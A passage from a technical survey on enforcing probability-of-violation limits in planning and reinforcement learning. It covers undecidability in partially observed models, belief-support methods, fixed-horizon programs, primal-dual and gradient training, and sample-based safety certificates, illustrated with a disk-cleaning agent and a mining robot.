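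McMahan's main result is that all these limits become manageable if the agent may overshoot them slightly. The algorithm gives the agent an allowance $b$ for its expected future cost. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also an allowance $b_{s'}$ for each possible next state, such that

$$c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,b_{s'}\le b.$$

If every step respects this inequality, the whole policy respects the original limit. Dividing the allowance among the next states is another knapsack problem, so the algorithm rounds the allowances up to multiples of a small unit and deals with the next states one at a time. Because it rounds up, it never excludes a policy that meets the limit. The resulting policy therefore earns at least as much as the best permitted policy, but may exceed the limit by a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. For a high-probability limit, the guarantee is

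$$\Pr\Big(\sum_t c_t>d+\varepsilon\Big)\le\delta+\varepsilon.$$

The method also covers *almost-sure* limits, which must hold with probability one, and *anytime* limits, which apply to the running total at every step. An anytime limit differs from a limit on the final total only if costs can be negative, as when a vehicle refuels. McMahan proves the results for finite horizons and states that they extend to infinite discounted problems.

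This was the first polynomial-time guarantee of any kind for chance constraints, but the polynomial has a high degree. For a single chance constraint, McMahan's bounds together give a running time proportional to $H^{19}/\varepsilon^9$, where $H$ is the horizon and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by 512, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by about half a million. The tolerance must also be small compared with δ, because if both are 1%, the agent may violate the limit twice as often as intended.

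### Why hiding the state can make the problem undecidable

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved a much stronger negative result in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003). No algorithm can decide, for every planning problem with uncertain outcomes and no fixed horizon, whether there is a plan that succeeds with more than a given probability.

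Their proof adapts an older result about *probabilistic finite automata*, machines with finitely many states that read a string of letters and move to a new state at random after each letter. No algorithm can always decide whether there is a string that a given automaton accepts with probability above one half. A POMDP without observations works the same way, with its actions corresponding to letters and a plan corresponding to a string.

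The theorem extends to discounted and undiscounted total rewards, to long-run averages and to pure avoidance, where the agent only has to stay out of certain states. A small construction shows why avoidance is no easier. Give the agent one action for each letter and an extra action, "stop". If the automaton is in an accepting state when the agent stops, the agent is safe forever. Otherwise a violation occurs. To prevent the agent from staying safe by never stopping, let each letter also end the run with probability 1%, half the time in permanent safety and half the time in a violation. If the agent plays $n$ letters that the automaton accepts with probability $p$, and then stops, its probability of staying safe forever is

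$$0.99^n\,p+\frac{1-0.99^n}{2}.$$

This is above one half exactly when $p$ is. Never stopping gives exactly one half, and randomising only gives an average of the probabilities for individual strings. An algorithm that could always decide whether some policy stays safe with probability above one half would therefore solve the automaton problem. The same construction works for a 5% limit. If the agent is permanently safe from the start in 90% of runs and faces the automaton in the other 10%, its lifetime risk is below 5% exactly when its probability of staying safe on the automaton is above one half.

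Approximation doesn't avoid the difficulty, because for undiscounted objectives, including lifetime risk, the approximate problem is undecidable too.

A search can still identify cases where no policy meets the limit. For any number of steps $T$, an algorithm can try every deterministic plan and find the highest probability of staying safe for $T$ steps. This probability never rises as $T$ grows, and in a finite model it tends to the highest achievable probability of staying safe forever. If no policy can keep the lifetime risk to 5% or less, the probability will eventually fall below 95%, and the search can stop. But if such a policy exists, the search may run forever without confirming it.

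The problem is hard partly because a good policy may need unlimited memory. Suppose each folder has a 50% chance of being the only copy of its data. The agent can run any number of independent searches for a backup, each of which is right 80% of the time, and it can skip any folder. If it deletes a folder only when "backup" results outnumber "no backup" results by $k$, the probability that a deleted folder was an only copy is $1/(1+4^k)$. To keep the total risk within 5% by allowing the $t$-th folder a risk proportional to $1/t^2$, the agent needs a lead of 3 on the first folder, 13 on the thousandth and 23 on the millionth.

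The agent can therefore delete any number of folders, each at some risk, and still have a lifetime risk of at most 5%. But the lead it requires has to keep growing. If the agent's memory has a fixed size, the lead must stop growing at some point, and the risk per folder then stops falling. An agent that keeps deleting folders after that point is certain to destroy an only copy eventually.

Fixing the size of the memory makes the problem decidable for deterministic policies, because there are only finitely many to check. Discounting also helps with approximation, because a long enough finite plan is almost as good as an infinite one. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* shows this for policies whose discounted payoff must reach a threshold with a given probability. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1 in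 the payoff, 757 steps are enough. Cutting the plan short doesn't work for a limit on lifetime risk, because a violation at step 758 counts as much as one at step 1.

Some undiscounted problems also become easier if the model has the right structure. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (2024) identifies a class of models without observations in which an algorithm can approximate the best long-run average. These models must satisfy a form of ergodicity, which broadly means that the influence of the starting state fades, whereas the effect of permanent harm does not.

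### Every-run limits depend only on what is possible

If no violation is acceptable, the agent needs to know only the set of possible states, called the *belief support*. A model with $n$ states has at most $2^n-1$ belief supports, so an algorithm can examine them all.

An algorithm can apply the earlier test for an invariant safe set to belief supports, the sets of states the agent considers possible, instead of to single states. It starts with a list of the supports that contain only safe states, then repeatedly deletes any support from which every action could lead, after some observation, to a support that isn't on the list. If the agent's initial support remains on the list when no more can be deleted, the agent can stay safe on every run.

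The disk-cleaning agent's search can be wrong in either direction, so even after a hundred searches have all found a backup, the support still includes the state in which there is no backup. Under an every-run limit, the agent therefore has to ask a colleague, and even that works only if the colleague is never wrong in the model.

*Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* studies plans that keep a property true forever, without using probabilities. It contrasts them with expected-reward planning, which is undecidable with an infinite horizon and partial observability.

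But a requirement with probability one isn't always this simple. In *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, Chatterjee and Chmelík study the requirement that the long-run average reward reach its maximum possible value with probability one. An algorithm can decide whether any finite-memory policy meets this requirement, but the problem is undecidable if the policy may use infinite memory.

Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs*, apply belief supports to a minimum payoff. They maximise the expected discounted payoff on condition that every run earns at least a set amount. If $x_B$ is the most that the agent can guarantee from a belief support $B$, then

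$$x_B=\max_a\min_o\big[r(B,a)+\gamma\,x_{B(a,o)}\big],$$

where $B(a,o)$ is the support after action $a$ and observation $o$. This describes a game against an opponent who always picks the worst possible observation. The transition probabilities don't appear in it at all.

Solving the equations can take exponential time because the number of belief supports can grow exponentially with the number of states. For example, ten yes-or-no facts about a server give 1,024 states and up to $2^{1024}$ supports. But many supports may be unreachable. For a rock-sampling problem with 10,207 states, the calculation took 184 seconds, after which the planner needed less than a second per action. Stopping the calculation early is safe because the unfinished values never overstate what the agent can guarantee. During the run, the planner tracks the belief support separately from its probability estimates,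 so errors in those estimates can't break the guarantee.

The efficient version assumes that the agent can observe its rewards, which may not hold for an agent that can destroy data without noticing. Without that assumption, calculating the exact guarantee is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in automata theory, although a cautious lower bound is still available.

### The mining robot

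Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that has to mine ore that is type 1 with probability 90% and type 2 with probability 10%. The robot can use a mining mode designed for one type, which succeeds if the ore is that type and fails catastrophically otherwise. It can use a safe mode, which succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. It can also spend a step using a sensor that identifies the ore with certainty. Success brings a reward of 100, and the discount factor γ is 1/2, so each step of delay halves the reward's value.

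Using the type 1 mode at once is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45 but fails catastrophically 10% of the time. Repeating the safe mode until it works never causes a catastrophe and is worth

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}0.4^k\times0.6\times\frac{100}{2^{k+1}}=37.5.$$

The values that Chatterjee and colleagues give for all the robot's policies make it possible to compare several forms of safety limit.

| Requirement | Best policy | Expected payoff | Probability of catastrophe |
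|---|---|---|---|
| None | Type 1 mode at once | 45 | 10% |
| At most 5% risk | Fair coin toss at the start: type 1 mode, or safe mode until it works | 41.25 | 5% |
| At most 5% risk, deterministic policy | Safe mode once, then type 1 mode if it fails | 39 | 4% |
| At most 5% remaining risk at every point in the run | Safe mode until it works | 37.5 | 0% |
| No catastrophe | Safe mode until it works | 37.5 | 0% |
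| Payoff of at least 5 on every run | Safe mode up to twice, then the sensor | 37 | 0% |

The requirement in the last row is stricter than avoiding catastrophe. If the robot keeps using the safe mode, it never damages anything, but an unlucky run can last so long that the discounted payoff falls below 5. If the robot uses the sensor after two failed attempts, the payoff is still 6.25.

This policy can't depend on the belief alone. The safe mode is equally likely to fail on either type of ore, so the robot's belief stays at 90% to 10% after a failure. Yet the robot should try the safe mode again after one failure and switch to the sensor after two. It therefore also has to remember how much payoff it still needs, measured at its current value. This amount starts at 5 and doubles with each failed attempt, to 10 and then 20. If the next attempt failed, the robot could guarantee only 12.5, which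 is enough when it needs 5 or 10 but not when it needs 20.

To get the best payoff under the 5% limit, the robot also has to remember the result of its coin toss. If it used only its belief, it would have to choose with the same odds after every failure. It could then use the type 1 mode at most 37.5% of the time, for an expected payoff of about 40.7 instead of 41.25. The difference is small here, but it means a planner can't just treat the belief as a visible state and look for the best rule that maps beliefs to actions. It also has to keep track of the risk budget or of earlier random choices.

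### Planning to a fixed end date

With a fixed horizon, the agent has finitely many possible histories, and a computer can in principle list them all. Khonji and colleagues show how to turn a high-probability limit into an expected-cost limit on this list. For each history $q$ that ends in an action, they calculate two numbers in advance: the expected reward $u_q$ that the last action contributes and the risk $r_q$ that it adds, both weighted by the probability of the history. Neither number depends on the rest of the plan. Planning then means choosing a value $x_q$ of 0 or 1 for each history:

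$$\max_x\sum_q u_q x_q\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_q r_q x_q\le\delta-r(b_0).$$

Here $r(b_0)$ is the probability that the agent starts in an unsafe state. Further conditions ensure that the chosen histories form a consistent plan, with at most one action after each observation. The result is an integer linear program in which the risk constraint has the same form as a limit on expected cost.

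The paper assumes that a violation ends the run, so an agent that can still act can infer that it has not failed. The disk-cleaning agent can't infer this, because it can destroy the only copy of some data and keep running. Its designers can still use an expected-cost formulation by recording in the hidden state whether a violation has occurred and assigning a cost only to the first one.

Without a safety limit, planning over a fixed short horizon takes polynomial time. Adding a limit makes finding the best deterministic plan NP-hard, as in the example with three jobs. Khonji and colleagues' approximation algorithm stays within the limit and earns at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward, whereas McMahan's algorithm gives up some safety.

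The running time is polynomial only for a fixed horizon, because the horizon appears in the exponent. With 10 commands and 10 possible outputs, there are about a billion histories after five commands. Khonji and colleagues have in mind tasks such as driving, where a plan covers perhaps the next 10 seconds. A follow-up, *Approximability and Efficient Algorithms for Constrained Fixed-Horizon POMDPs*, adds a heuristic search that skips many of these histories, and reports better results than the leading fixed-horizon planner for chance constraints.

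If the plan may randomise, the variables no longer have to be 0 or 1, and the problem becomes an ordinary linear program over the same list of histories. Khonji and colleagues argue that users rarely trust random decisions in safety-critical systems. That concern is reasonable, but *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* points out that the best deterministic policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best randomised one.

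### Learning to estimate the risk

When a problem has too many possibilities to list, a planner can learn to estimate the risk. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network that takes a summary of the belief and predicts the expected reward, good actions to try and the probability of a violation from now on. To choose an action, the planner simulates possible futures and uses the network's predictions for the parts it doesn't simulate. The stated limit applies to the probability of ever failing, with no fixed horizon.

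The planner combines the risk at the current step, $p$, with the estimated later risk, $p'$, as $p+(1-p)p'$, which assumes that the two failures are independent. Hidden state often makes them dependent. For example, if a single hidden flaw has a 5% probability and would cause failure at both steps, the true risk is 5%, but the formula gives 9.75%. The planner can also scale down later risk by an optional factor, but if that factor is below 1, the estimate is no longer a lifetime probability.

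At first, the planner permits only actions whose estimated risk is within the target. If the actions it tries look too risky, it raises the permitted risk for that belief. It can lower the permitted risk again, but never below the original target. Moss and colleagues tested this on three problems: finding a location with noisy sensors, avoiding aircraft collisions and storing carbon dioxide underground without leaks. The table shows the failure rate over 100 runs, with the mean return in brackets.

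| Problem | Target | Full planner | Fixed threshold | No neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a location | 1% | 1% (13.07) | 66% (27.47) | 1% (1.86) |
| Avoiding collisions | 1% | 0% (−0.74) | 3% (−1.00) | 32% (0.00) |
| Storing carbon dioxide | 5% | 5% (2.62) | 69% (6.18) | 100% (6.87) |

Surprisingly, the planner with a fixed threshold failed much more often. Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed threshold can't respond to the outcomes of the planner's actions. The scoring rule is probably another reason. An action whose risk exceeds the threshold scores zero, so when every action exceeds it, they all tie and the planner chooses without regard to risk.

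The full planner appeared to meet its target in all three problems, but 100 runs leave the true failure rate uncertain. One failure in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and five failures with a rate of about 11%. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the threshold may cause deviations from the target. Another weakness is that the network's input contains only the mean and standard deviation of the belief. Two beliefs can match on both and still assign very different probabilities to a rare disaster. The limit has an infinite horizon, but all three tasks end, so the results are limited evidence about an agent that has to stay safe indefinitely.

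### Acting on recent history

An agent can act on only its most recent observations and actions instead of estimating a belief. This makes the number of situations finite, so the methods for visible states apply. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* studies how far such a policy can violate the real limit.

The paper treats each window of $l$ actions and $l+1$ observations as a state in a new decision process. A policy can meet the expected-cost limit in this process and violate it in the real one, because windows that look the same may follow different earlier events. To bound the error, the paper assumes *filter stability*. Take any two histories and add the same action and observation to both. The distance between the resulting beliefs must shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ. Under this assumption, the expected discounted cost of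 a policy differs between the two processes by at most

$$\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

for costs between 0 and 1 per step. If the designer lowers the limit by this amount, every policy that meets the lowered limit on recent history also meets the original limit in reality. That is possible only if the window is long enough for the error to be small compared with the safety margin that the safest policies leave.

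The error shrinks quickly as the window grows, but the number of possible windows grows quickly too. If γ is 0.99, κ is 0.5, and the largest possible discounted cost is 100, $l$ has to be 18 to bring the error below 0.1. With 5 observations and 4 actions, as in the paper's grid world, there are then about $10^{24}$ possible windows. This is a worst-case calculation, and in the grid-world experiments longer windows did bring the reward and the cost closer to their targets.

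The learning algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the weight it gives to cost. The weight rises if the policy exceeds the limit and falls if it doesn't. After $K$ rounds, the part of the error due to stopping early is proportional to $1/\sqrt K$. But the guarantee applies to the average over all the policies produced, so the final policy may still exceed the limit. Picking one of these policies at random would preserve the average, though the chosen policy would sometimes exceed the limit.

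Filter stability is a plausible assumption for a robot whose position changes all the time, since old information about its position soon becomes irrelevant. It fails for permanent harm that the agent can't detect. Suppose one history contains a deletion that may have destroyed the only copy of some data, and another history doesn't. If the agent then does work that reveals nothing about the data, the beliefs from the two histories stay just as far apart, so no κ above zero satisfies the assumption. The hidden record of past violations, which turns a lifetime limit into an expected-cost limit, causes the same problem unless later observations reveal its contents.

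### Violations that the agent never notices

An agent that deletes a folder after one "backup found" result has a 2.3% chance of having destroyed the only copy. If it gets no later evidence about whether the data survived, its estimate stays at 2.3% forever, even though the data is either gone or intact. Under Lévy's law, the remaining risk tends to 0 on safe runs and to 1 on the others. The law doesn't apply to this estimate because the agent can never tell from its history which kind of run it is on.

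When violations are hidden, the agent also can't learn from a safe record. Suppose again that there is a 5% chance that the agent is of an unsafe type, with a 1% hazard at every step, but its violations are now hidden. After 1,000 steps, the agent's probability that it is of the unsafe type is still 5%, compared with 0.0002% when violations are visible and none has occurred. Its probability that a violation has already happened has risen to almost 5% and stays there.

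A planner can still enforce a limit on lifetime risk in this situation, because it can calculate the risk of each action in advance from the model. But it has to keep the probability of past harm separate from the risk of future harm. If it stopped the agent whenever the estimated probability of a past or future violation exceeded 2%, the disk-cleaning agent would stop for good after its first deletion, even if all its remaining actions were safe.

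## How is an agent trained to meet a limit on the probability of violation?

A training algorithm usually lacks the model that a planner uses to calculate the risk of each action. Instead, it runs the agent many times, often in a simulator, records the reward and any violations, and adjusts the policy, which is typically a neural network. The adjustments follow a *policy gradient*, an estimate of how the average reward would change if each parameter of the network changed slightly.

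Standard training algorithms work with quantities that add up step by step, as rewards do. The probability of a violation is defined over a whole run, so most methods either replace it with a sum or change the state so that it can be written as one.

### Counting unsafe steps

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, train an agent to stay in a safe set for a whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. For runs of fixed length, they limit the expected number of unsafe steps to δ. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one unsafe step is then at most δ.

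Their *primal-dual* algorithm works like the one for policies that act on recent history. It alternates between improving the policy and adjusting a weight λ, which here is an extra reward for every safe step. They prove that, with a sufficiently expressive network, replacing the limit with the right weight changes the best achievable value by an arbitrarily small amount. Even the right weight may not determine the policy, as in the earlier example of the quick and gentle commands.

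For an agent with no end date, the guarantee covers only the steps up to a chosen time $T$. The algorithm has to keep the expected discounted number of unsafe steps below $\delta\gamma^T$, which is about 4 in 10 million when δ = 1%, γ = 0.99 and $T$ = 1,000. To ensure that some policy can meet this limit, the theorem assumes that there is a policy whose lifetime probability of a violation is at most about 4 in a billion. Parking would qualify in the work-or-park example, but many agents have no option that safe.

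### Gradients of the probability itself

Counting unsafe steps penalises a run more the longer it stays unsafe, so it can rule out policies that meet the real limit. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bound the reward that this loses. For runs from step 0 to step $T$, the loss is at most

$$\hat\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

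where $\hat\lambda$ is the price of safety under the stricter limit, measured as the reward gained per unit of relaxation in the required share of safe steps. The loss is small if safety is cheap. A smaller δ also helps, unless it drives up the price.

This loss is avoidable. With an undiscounted cost on entering a "violated" state, the ordinary algorithms can limit the probability itself.

Chen and colleagues take a different route and use the gradient of the probability directly. Lu and Yi use the same idea in a form that is easy to read. Let χ be 1 on a run with a violation and 0 on any other run. For a policy π that acts on its history $h_t$,

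$$\nabla\Pr(\text{violation})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\chi\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

After a run with a violation, training makes every action in that run less likely, including the harmless ones. The effect on harmless actions averages out only over many runs. If 1% of runs contain a violation, only about ten in 1,000 runs provide any information.

This gradient is useful when the state is hidden because its formula contains only the policy's action probabilities and χ, with no states or transition probabilities. A simulator can determine χ from the true state even if the agent never could. The disk-cleaning agent can therefore learn from a file loss that it would never have noticed.

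Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, look for a compromise between the noisy direct gradient and the crude count by rewarding the agent for each window of $N+1$ consecutive safe steps. With $N=0$ this reward counts the safe steps, and with $N=T$ its expected value is the probability of a safe run. They prove that, for every $N$ in between, a policy that meets the windowed limit also meets the original limit on the probability of violation.

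The three versions were tested on six simulated tasks in which a ball or a car has to run along an avenue, circle inside a boundary or reach goals among obstacles. Each run lasted 200 steps, and the target was for 95% of runs to be safe. The table gives the share of safe runs at the end of training, with the mean return in brackets.

| Task | Count of unsafe steps | Direct gradient | Windows of six steps |
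|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 60% (374) | 61% (3) | 87% (380) |
| Car, run | 56% (241) | 87% (71) | 88% (230) |
| Ball, circle | 63% (103) | 81% (18) | 84% (143) |
| Car, circle | 75% (55) | 96% (27) | 82% (64) |
| Ball, reach | 66% (0.93) | 76% (−0.66) | 80% (1.48) |
| Car, reach | 89% (1.18) | 97% (0.01) | 88% (1.69) |

The windows offer the best compromise, but only two of the 18 policies reached 95%, and both gave up most of the reward. The theorem is about policies that satisfy the windowed limit, and training didn't find them, so this result doesn't contradict it. The algorithm raises λ whenever fewer than 95% of runs are safe, so λ should still have been rising when training stopped after 3,000 iterations, and longer training might have helped.

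Even a policy that met the target would have met it only for runs of 200 steps. If a policy is safe in 88% of 200-step runs and its hazard stays the same, it will be safe in only 28% of 2,000-step runs.

### Tail risk

A limit on conditional value at risk can stand in for a probability limit. If the average cost of the worst fraction δ of runs is at most $d$, the cost exceeds $d$ with probability at most δ. Otherwise the worst fraction δ would consist entirely of runs that cost more than $d$, and so would their average. An equivalent formula makes it possible to train on this quantity:

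$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(D)=\min_z\Big\{z+\tfrac1\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(D-z,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed $z$, the right-hand side is an expected cost, so an algorithm can adjust the policy and $z$ in turn.

Unlike a probability limit, a tail-risk limit takes severity into account, but this advantage disappears for a single catastrophe that either happens or doesn't. If the cost is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the conditional value at risk at level $\delta$ is $p/\delta$, up to a maximum of 1. Limiting it to 0.5 at the 5% level is therefore the same as limiting $p$ to 2.5%. The conditional value at risk is also no easier to estimate than the probability of violation, since at the 1% level only ten runs in a thousand belong to the tail.

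### Putting the budget into the state

An agent that tracks its accumulated cost can become more careful as it approaches its budget. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and subtracts a penalty from the reward only on runs that exceed the budget. The form of the penalty determines the kind of limit. A fixed penalty corresponds to a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget. A penalty proportional to the excess corresponds to a limit on the average excess, which is closely related to conditional value at risk. An infinite penalty requires every run to stay within the budget.

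Their guarantee for the fixed fine has a short proof. Let $R^*$ be the best reward with no limit, $R_0$ the best reward of any policy that never exceeds the budget, and $F$ the fine. The second of these policies pays no fines, so the best policy under the fine must score at least $R_0$. Its reward is at most $R^*$, so

$$R^*-F\,\Pr(\text{violation})\ge R_0,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \Pr(\text{violation})\le\frac{R^*-R_0}{F}.$$

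If training finds the best policy, a large enough penalty therefore keeps the probability of violation within any limit. Jiang and colleagues prove this for finite horizons, but the argument holds whenever the rewards are finite.

For the work-or-park agent, $R^*$ is 10,000 steps of work and $R_0$ is zero, so the guarantee sets the fine at 200,000 for a 5% limit. That fine keeps the risk below 5%, but only because the agent parks at once and does no work. Each working step earns 1 and has a 0.0001 chance of incurring the fine, so work is worthwhile only when the fine is below 10,000. No fine makes the agent work for about 500 steps and then stop. Under the theorem, the policy that results from any fine is optimal for some probability limit, but there may be limits that no fine matches.

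The experiments don't test the probability limit. In a grid world with pits and runs of up to 200 steps, the two versions of the algorithm kept the expected cost within a limit of 2 after about 1,000 training runs, while a competing method exceeded the limit by more than twice its value. A later version of the paper, *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (2024), adds two robot-navigation tasks with an expected-cost limit of 15, on which the method earned the most reward of those that met the limit. It also did marginally better than a specialised algorithm on a traffic-merging task with a tail-risk limit. The paper leaves out probability limits on the grounds that no method was available for comparison, though Chen and colleagues had by then published theirs.

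Sauté RL (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) also tracks the budget in the state. According to Jiang and colleagues, it aims for limits that hold with probability one and gives an infinitely bad reward once the budget is gone. In their small routing example, a policy that always had to respect the budget earned a reward of 3, while one that had to respect it only on average earned 4. The difference comes from the stricter limit, so it doesn't show that either algorithm is better.

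All of these methods assume the agent can observe its costs. If it can't, the simulator can still apply the penalties during training, but the agent has to act on an estimate of its accumulated cost.

### Why a coin toss between two actions is enough

In several earlier examples, the best policy was random. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the best policy never needs to randomise between more than two actions in any state, even if infinitely many are available. The result requires the state to be visible, the set of actions to be compact, and the rewards and dynamics to be continuous.

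The reason can be seen by plotting each action as a point, with its probability of staying safe on one axis and its expected reward on the other. Randomising between actions produces weighted averages of these points, which fill the smallest convex region that contains them. For any required level of safety, the best reward is on the edge of this region, and every point on the edge lies on a line between two of the original points.

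The earlier job had a slow method (worth 4, no risk) and a fast one (worth 10, 3% risk). If we add a medium method worth 9 with a 2% risk, the best policy under the same 1% limit chooses slow or medium with equal probability, for an average of 6.5 instead of 6. Including the fast method in this mixture while staying within the limit would lower the average.

The theorem's limit applies to a moving window. From every safe state, the next $T$ steps must all be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. With $T$ = 512 and δ = 5%, the work-or-park agent is allowed to work forever, because its risk over the next 512 steps is always 4.99%. Shen and colleagues reasonably choose a finite window, because no policy can guarantee safety forever when the disturbances are unbounded. However, a finite window limits the rate of violations but not the risk over the agent's lifetime.

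In a simulated navigation problem, a point had to travel from one corner to a goal past dangerous regions, with random disturbances to its movements. At a measured violation rate of 17% over 1,000 runs, the deterministic policy had a mean reward of 0.87 and the coin-tossing policy 1.83. The deterministic policy always went round the dangerous regions, while the coin-tossing policy sometimes took the shorter route between them and compensated with a more cautious detour the rest of the time. Once the permitted rate reached about 22%, the deterministic policy could also take the short route, and the coin-tossing policy lost its advantage.

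For larger problems, Shen and colleagues train several policies under different limits, then use a linear program to choose two of them and the odds of the coin toss that decides which one to use. They tested this on navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a standard benchmark, using four existing algorithms and limits on expected cost instead of probability. The coin toss raised the reward wherever the curve of reward against the cost limit was convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve lies above it, and made no difference elsewhere.

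The linear program averages the results of complete runs, which is right if the agent tosses the coin once and follows the chosen policy to the end. But in the published procedure the agent tosses the coin again at every step, so the calculated averages may not apply. For example, if one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, switching between them at random could lead the agent into the obstacle.

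### Certifying the probability from samples

Lu and Yi go furthest in proving that the outcome of training meets a high-probability limit. They assume that the agent can see the state, and they limit the probability that the discounted cost exceeds $d$. They compute an upper bound on this probability instead of replacing it with an expected cost.

They first make the problem finite. The agent's remaining budget becomes a whole number of small units of size η, and a *tail allowance* α covers everything after the last step considered. For costs of at most 1 per step, the last step $H$, the initial budget $b_0$ and the charge $w_h$ for an action at step $h$ are

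$$H=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\alpha}}{1-\gamma}\right\rceil,\qquad b_0=\left\lfloor\frac{d-\alpha}{\eta}\right\rfloor,\qquad w_h(s,a)=\left\lceil\frac{\gamma^h C(s,a)}{\eta}\right\rceil.$$

The method rounds the budget down and each charge up, so rounding errors can only make the limit stricter. With $d$ = 0.5, α = 0.01, η = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the agent starts with 490 units. A cost of 1 at step 100 uses 367 units, and another at step 205 uses 128. Together they exceed the budget by 5 units, even though the true discounted total, 0.493, is below $d$.

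Next comes a table of violation probabilities. Let $q_h(s,b)$ be the probability that the budget runs out by step $H$, starting from state $s$ at step $h$ with $b$ units left. If the policy chooses action $a$ there, then

$$q_h(s,b)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,q_{h+1}\big(s',\,b-w_h(s,a)\big),$$

and $q_H(s,b)$ is 1 if $b$ is negative and 0 otherwise. An overdrawn budget stays overdrawn. Working backwards from step $H$ gives the violation probability of the whole policy at the start.

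In training, the transition probabilities $T$ are unknown. The algorithm draws $n$ sample outcomes for each action in each state and forms the set of all probability distributions that are reasonably compatible with them. A distribution belongs to the set if its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed frequencies, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, is at most

$$\kappa_n=\frac{(k-1)\ln(n+1)+\ln(|S||A|/\zeta)}{n},$$

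where $k$ is the largest number of possible next states and ζ the accepted probability that any of the sets misses the truth. At each step of the recursion, the algorithm then uses the worst distribution in the set. The result is a *pessimistic certificate*, an upper bound on the true violation probability.

The algorithm uses the same samples to certify every policy at once. This matters because it picks its policy after looking at the data. Even with 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 95 trillion deterministic policies that depend only on the state, too many to test each on its own data. One confidence set per state and action is enough for all of them. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose certificates are within the limit, less a small margin. If there are none, it reports that the problem is unresolved.

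### An infinite horizon of 922 steps

Lu and Yi's limit is formally infinite-horizon, as they describe it. But at γ = 0.99 with a tail allowance of 0.01, the formula for $H$ gives 922, so an agent that incurred the maximum cost at every step from step 922 on would add less than 0.01 to its discounted total. The main theorem uses a smaller allowance, which raises $H$ to 1,407 unless the required accuracy is extremely fine.

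The effective horizon is even shorter for a single catastrophe. If destroying a database costs 1 and the budget is 0.5, a loss at step 68 exceeds the budget, but a loss at step 69 doesn't, because its discounted cost is 0.4998. An agent that takes one step a minute would reach step 69 in little more than an hour. The certificate is a valid proof about the discounted sum, but it doesn't prove that the database will probably survive.

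### How many samples the certificate needs

Suppose some policy meets the rounded limit with a margin of ρ to spare. With high probability, the algorithm then returns a policy that meets the original limit and earns within ε of the best policy with that margin. Let $L=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Up to constants and logarithms, the total number of samples that the algorithm needs is

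$$|S||A|\left(\frac{L^3}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{L}{\rho^2}\right).$$

The first term is the usual number of samples needed to estimate rewards, and the second is the number needed to certify safety near the limit. At γ = 0.99, with ε = 0.5 and a margin of half a percentage point, each term is 4 million samples per state-action pair.

Lu and Yi prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. In their hard case, each state has one safe action and others that are slightly less safe. Over $L$ steps, a difference of $\rho$ in total risk comes from a difference of about $\rho/L$ per step. Detecting a difference that small takes about $L/\rho^2$ samples for each state and action.

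The harder limit adds surprisingly little. For the same accuracy in reward, the first term is no larger than in problems without a limit. High-probability limits therefore seem to be difficult more because of the computation they require than the data, at least under the theorem's assumptions.

Those assumptions are strong. The algorithm must be able to sample any action in any state, including dangerous ones, any number of times. This is reasonable in a simulator but unacceptable on a company's servers. Each action can have only a bounded number of possible next states. The theorem also assumes a planner that solves the resulting optimisation problem, which Lu and Yi prove is NP-hard, and it covers only deterministic policies.

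A second algorithm drops the sampling assumption and trains a randomised policy on complete runs, using the gradient formula given earlier. Its guarantee about reward is weak, because training may end at a policy that is only locally optimal, but its guarantee about safety is better. The algorithm tests the trained policy on fresh runs, adds a margin to the measured violation rate, and accepts the policy only if the total is within the limit. If the error probability is set to 5%, the chance that the algorithm accepts a policy that breaks the limit is at most 5%.

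### Lu and Yi's experiments

The first experiment uses a small artificial problem with eight decision states, each with a safe and a risky action, and a discount factor of γ = 0.95. The discounted cost may exceed 0.5 with probability at most 13%. A visit to the single bad state costs 1 before discounting, so it counts as a violation only if it happens by step 13. The comparison method limits the expected discounted cost to 0.065, which by Markov's inequality keeps the probability of violation at or below 13%.

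With 1,000 samples per state and action, the certificate was too pessimistic for any policy to pass. With 2,000, a policy passed in 30 of the 150 trials, and with 5,000, a policy passed in all 150. Every policy that passed met the limit under the true model. With 8 million samples, the mean return was 4.400, compared with 4.404 for the best deterministic policy and 3.908 for the expected-cost method.

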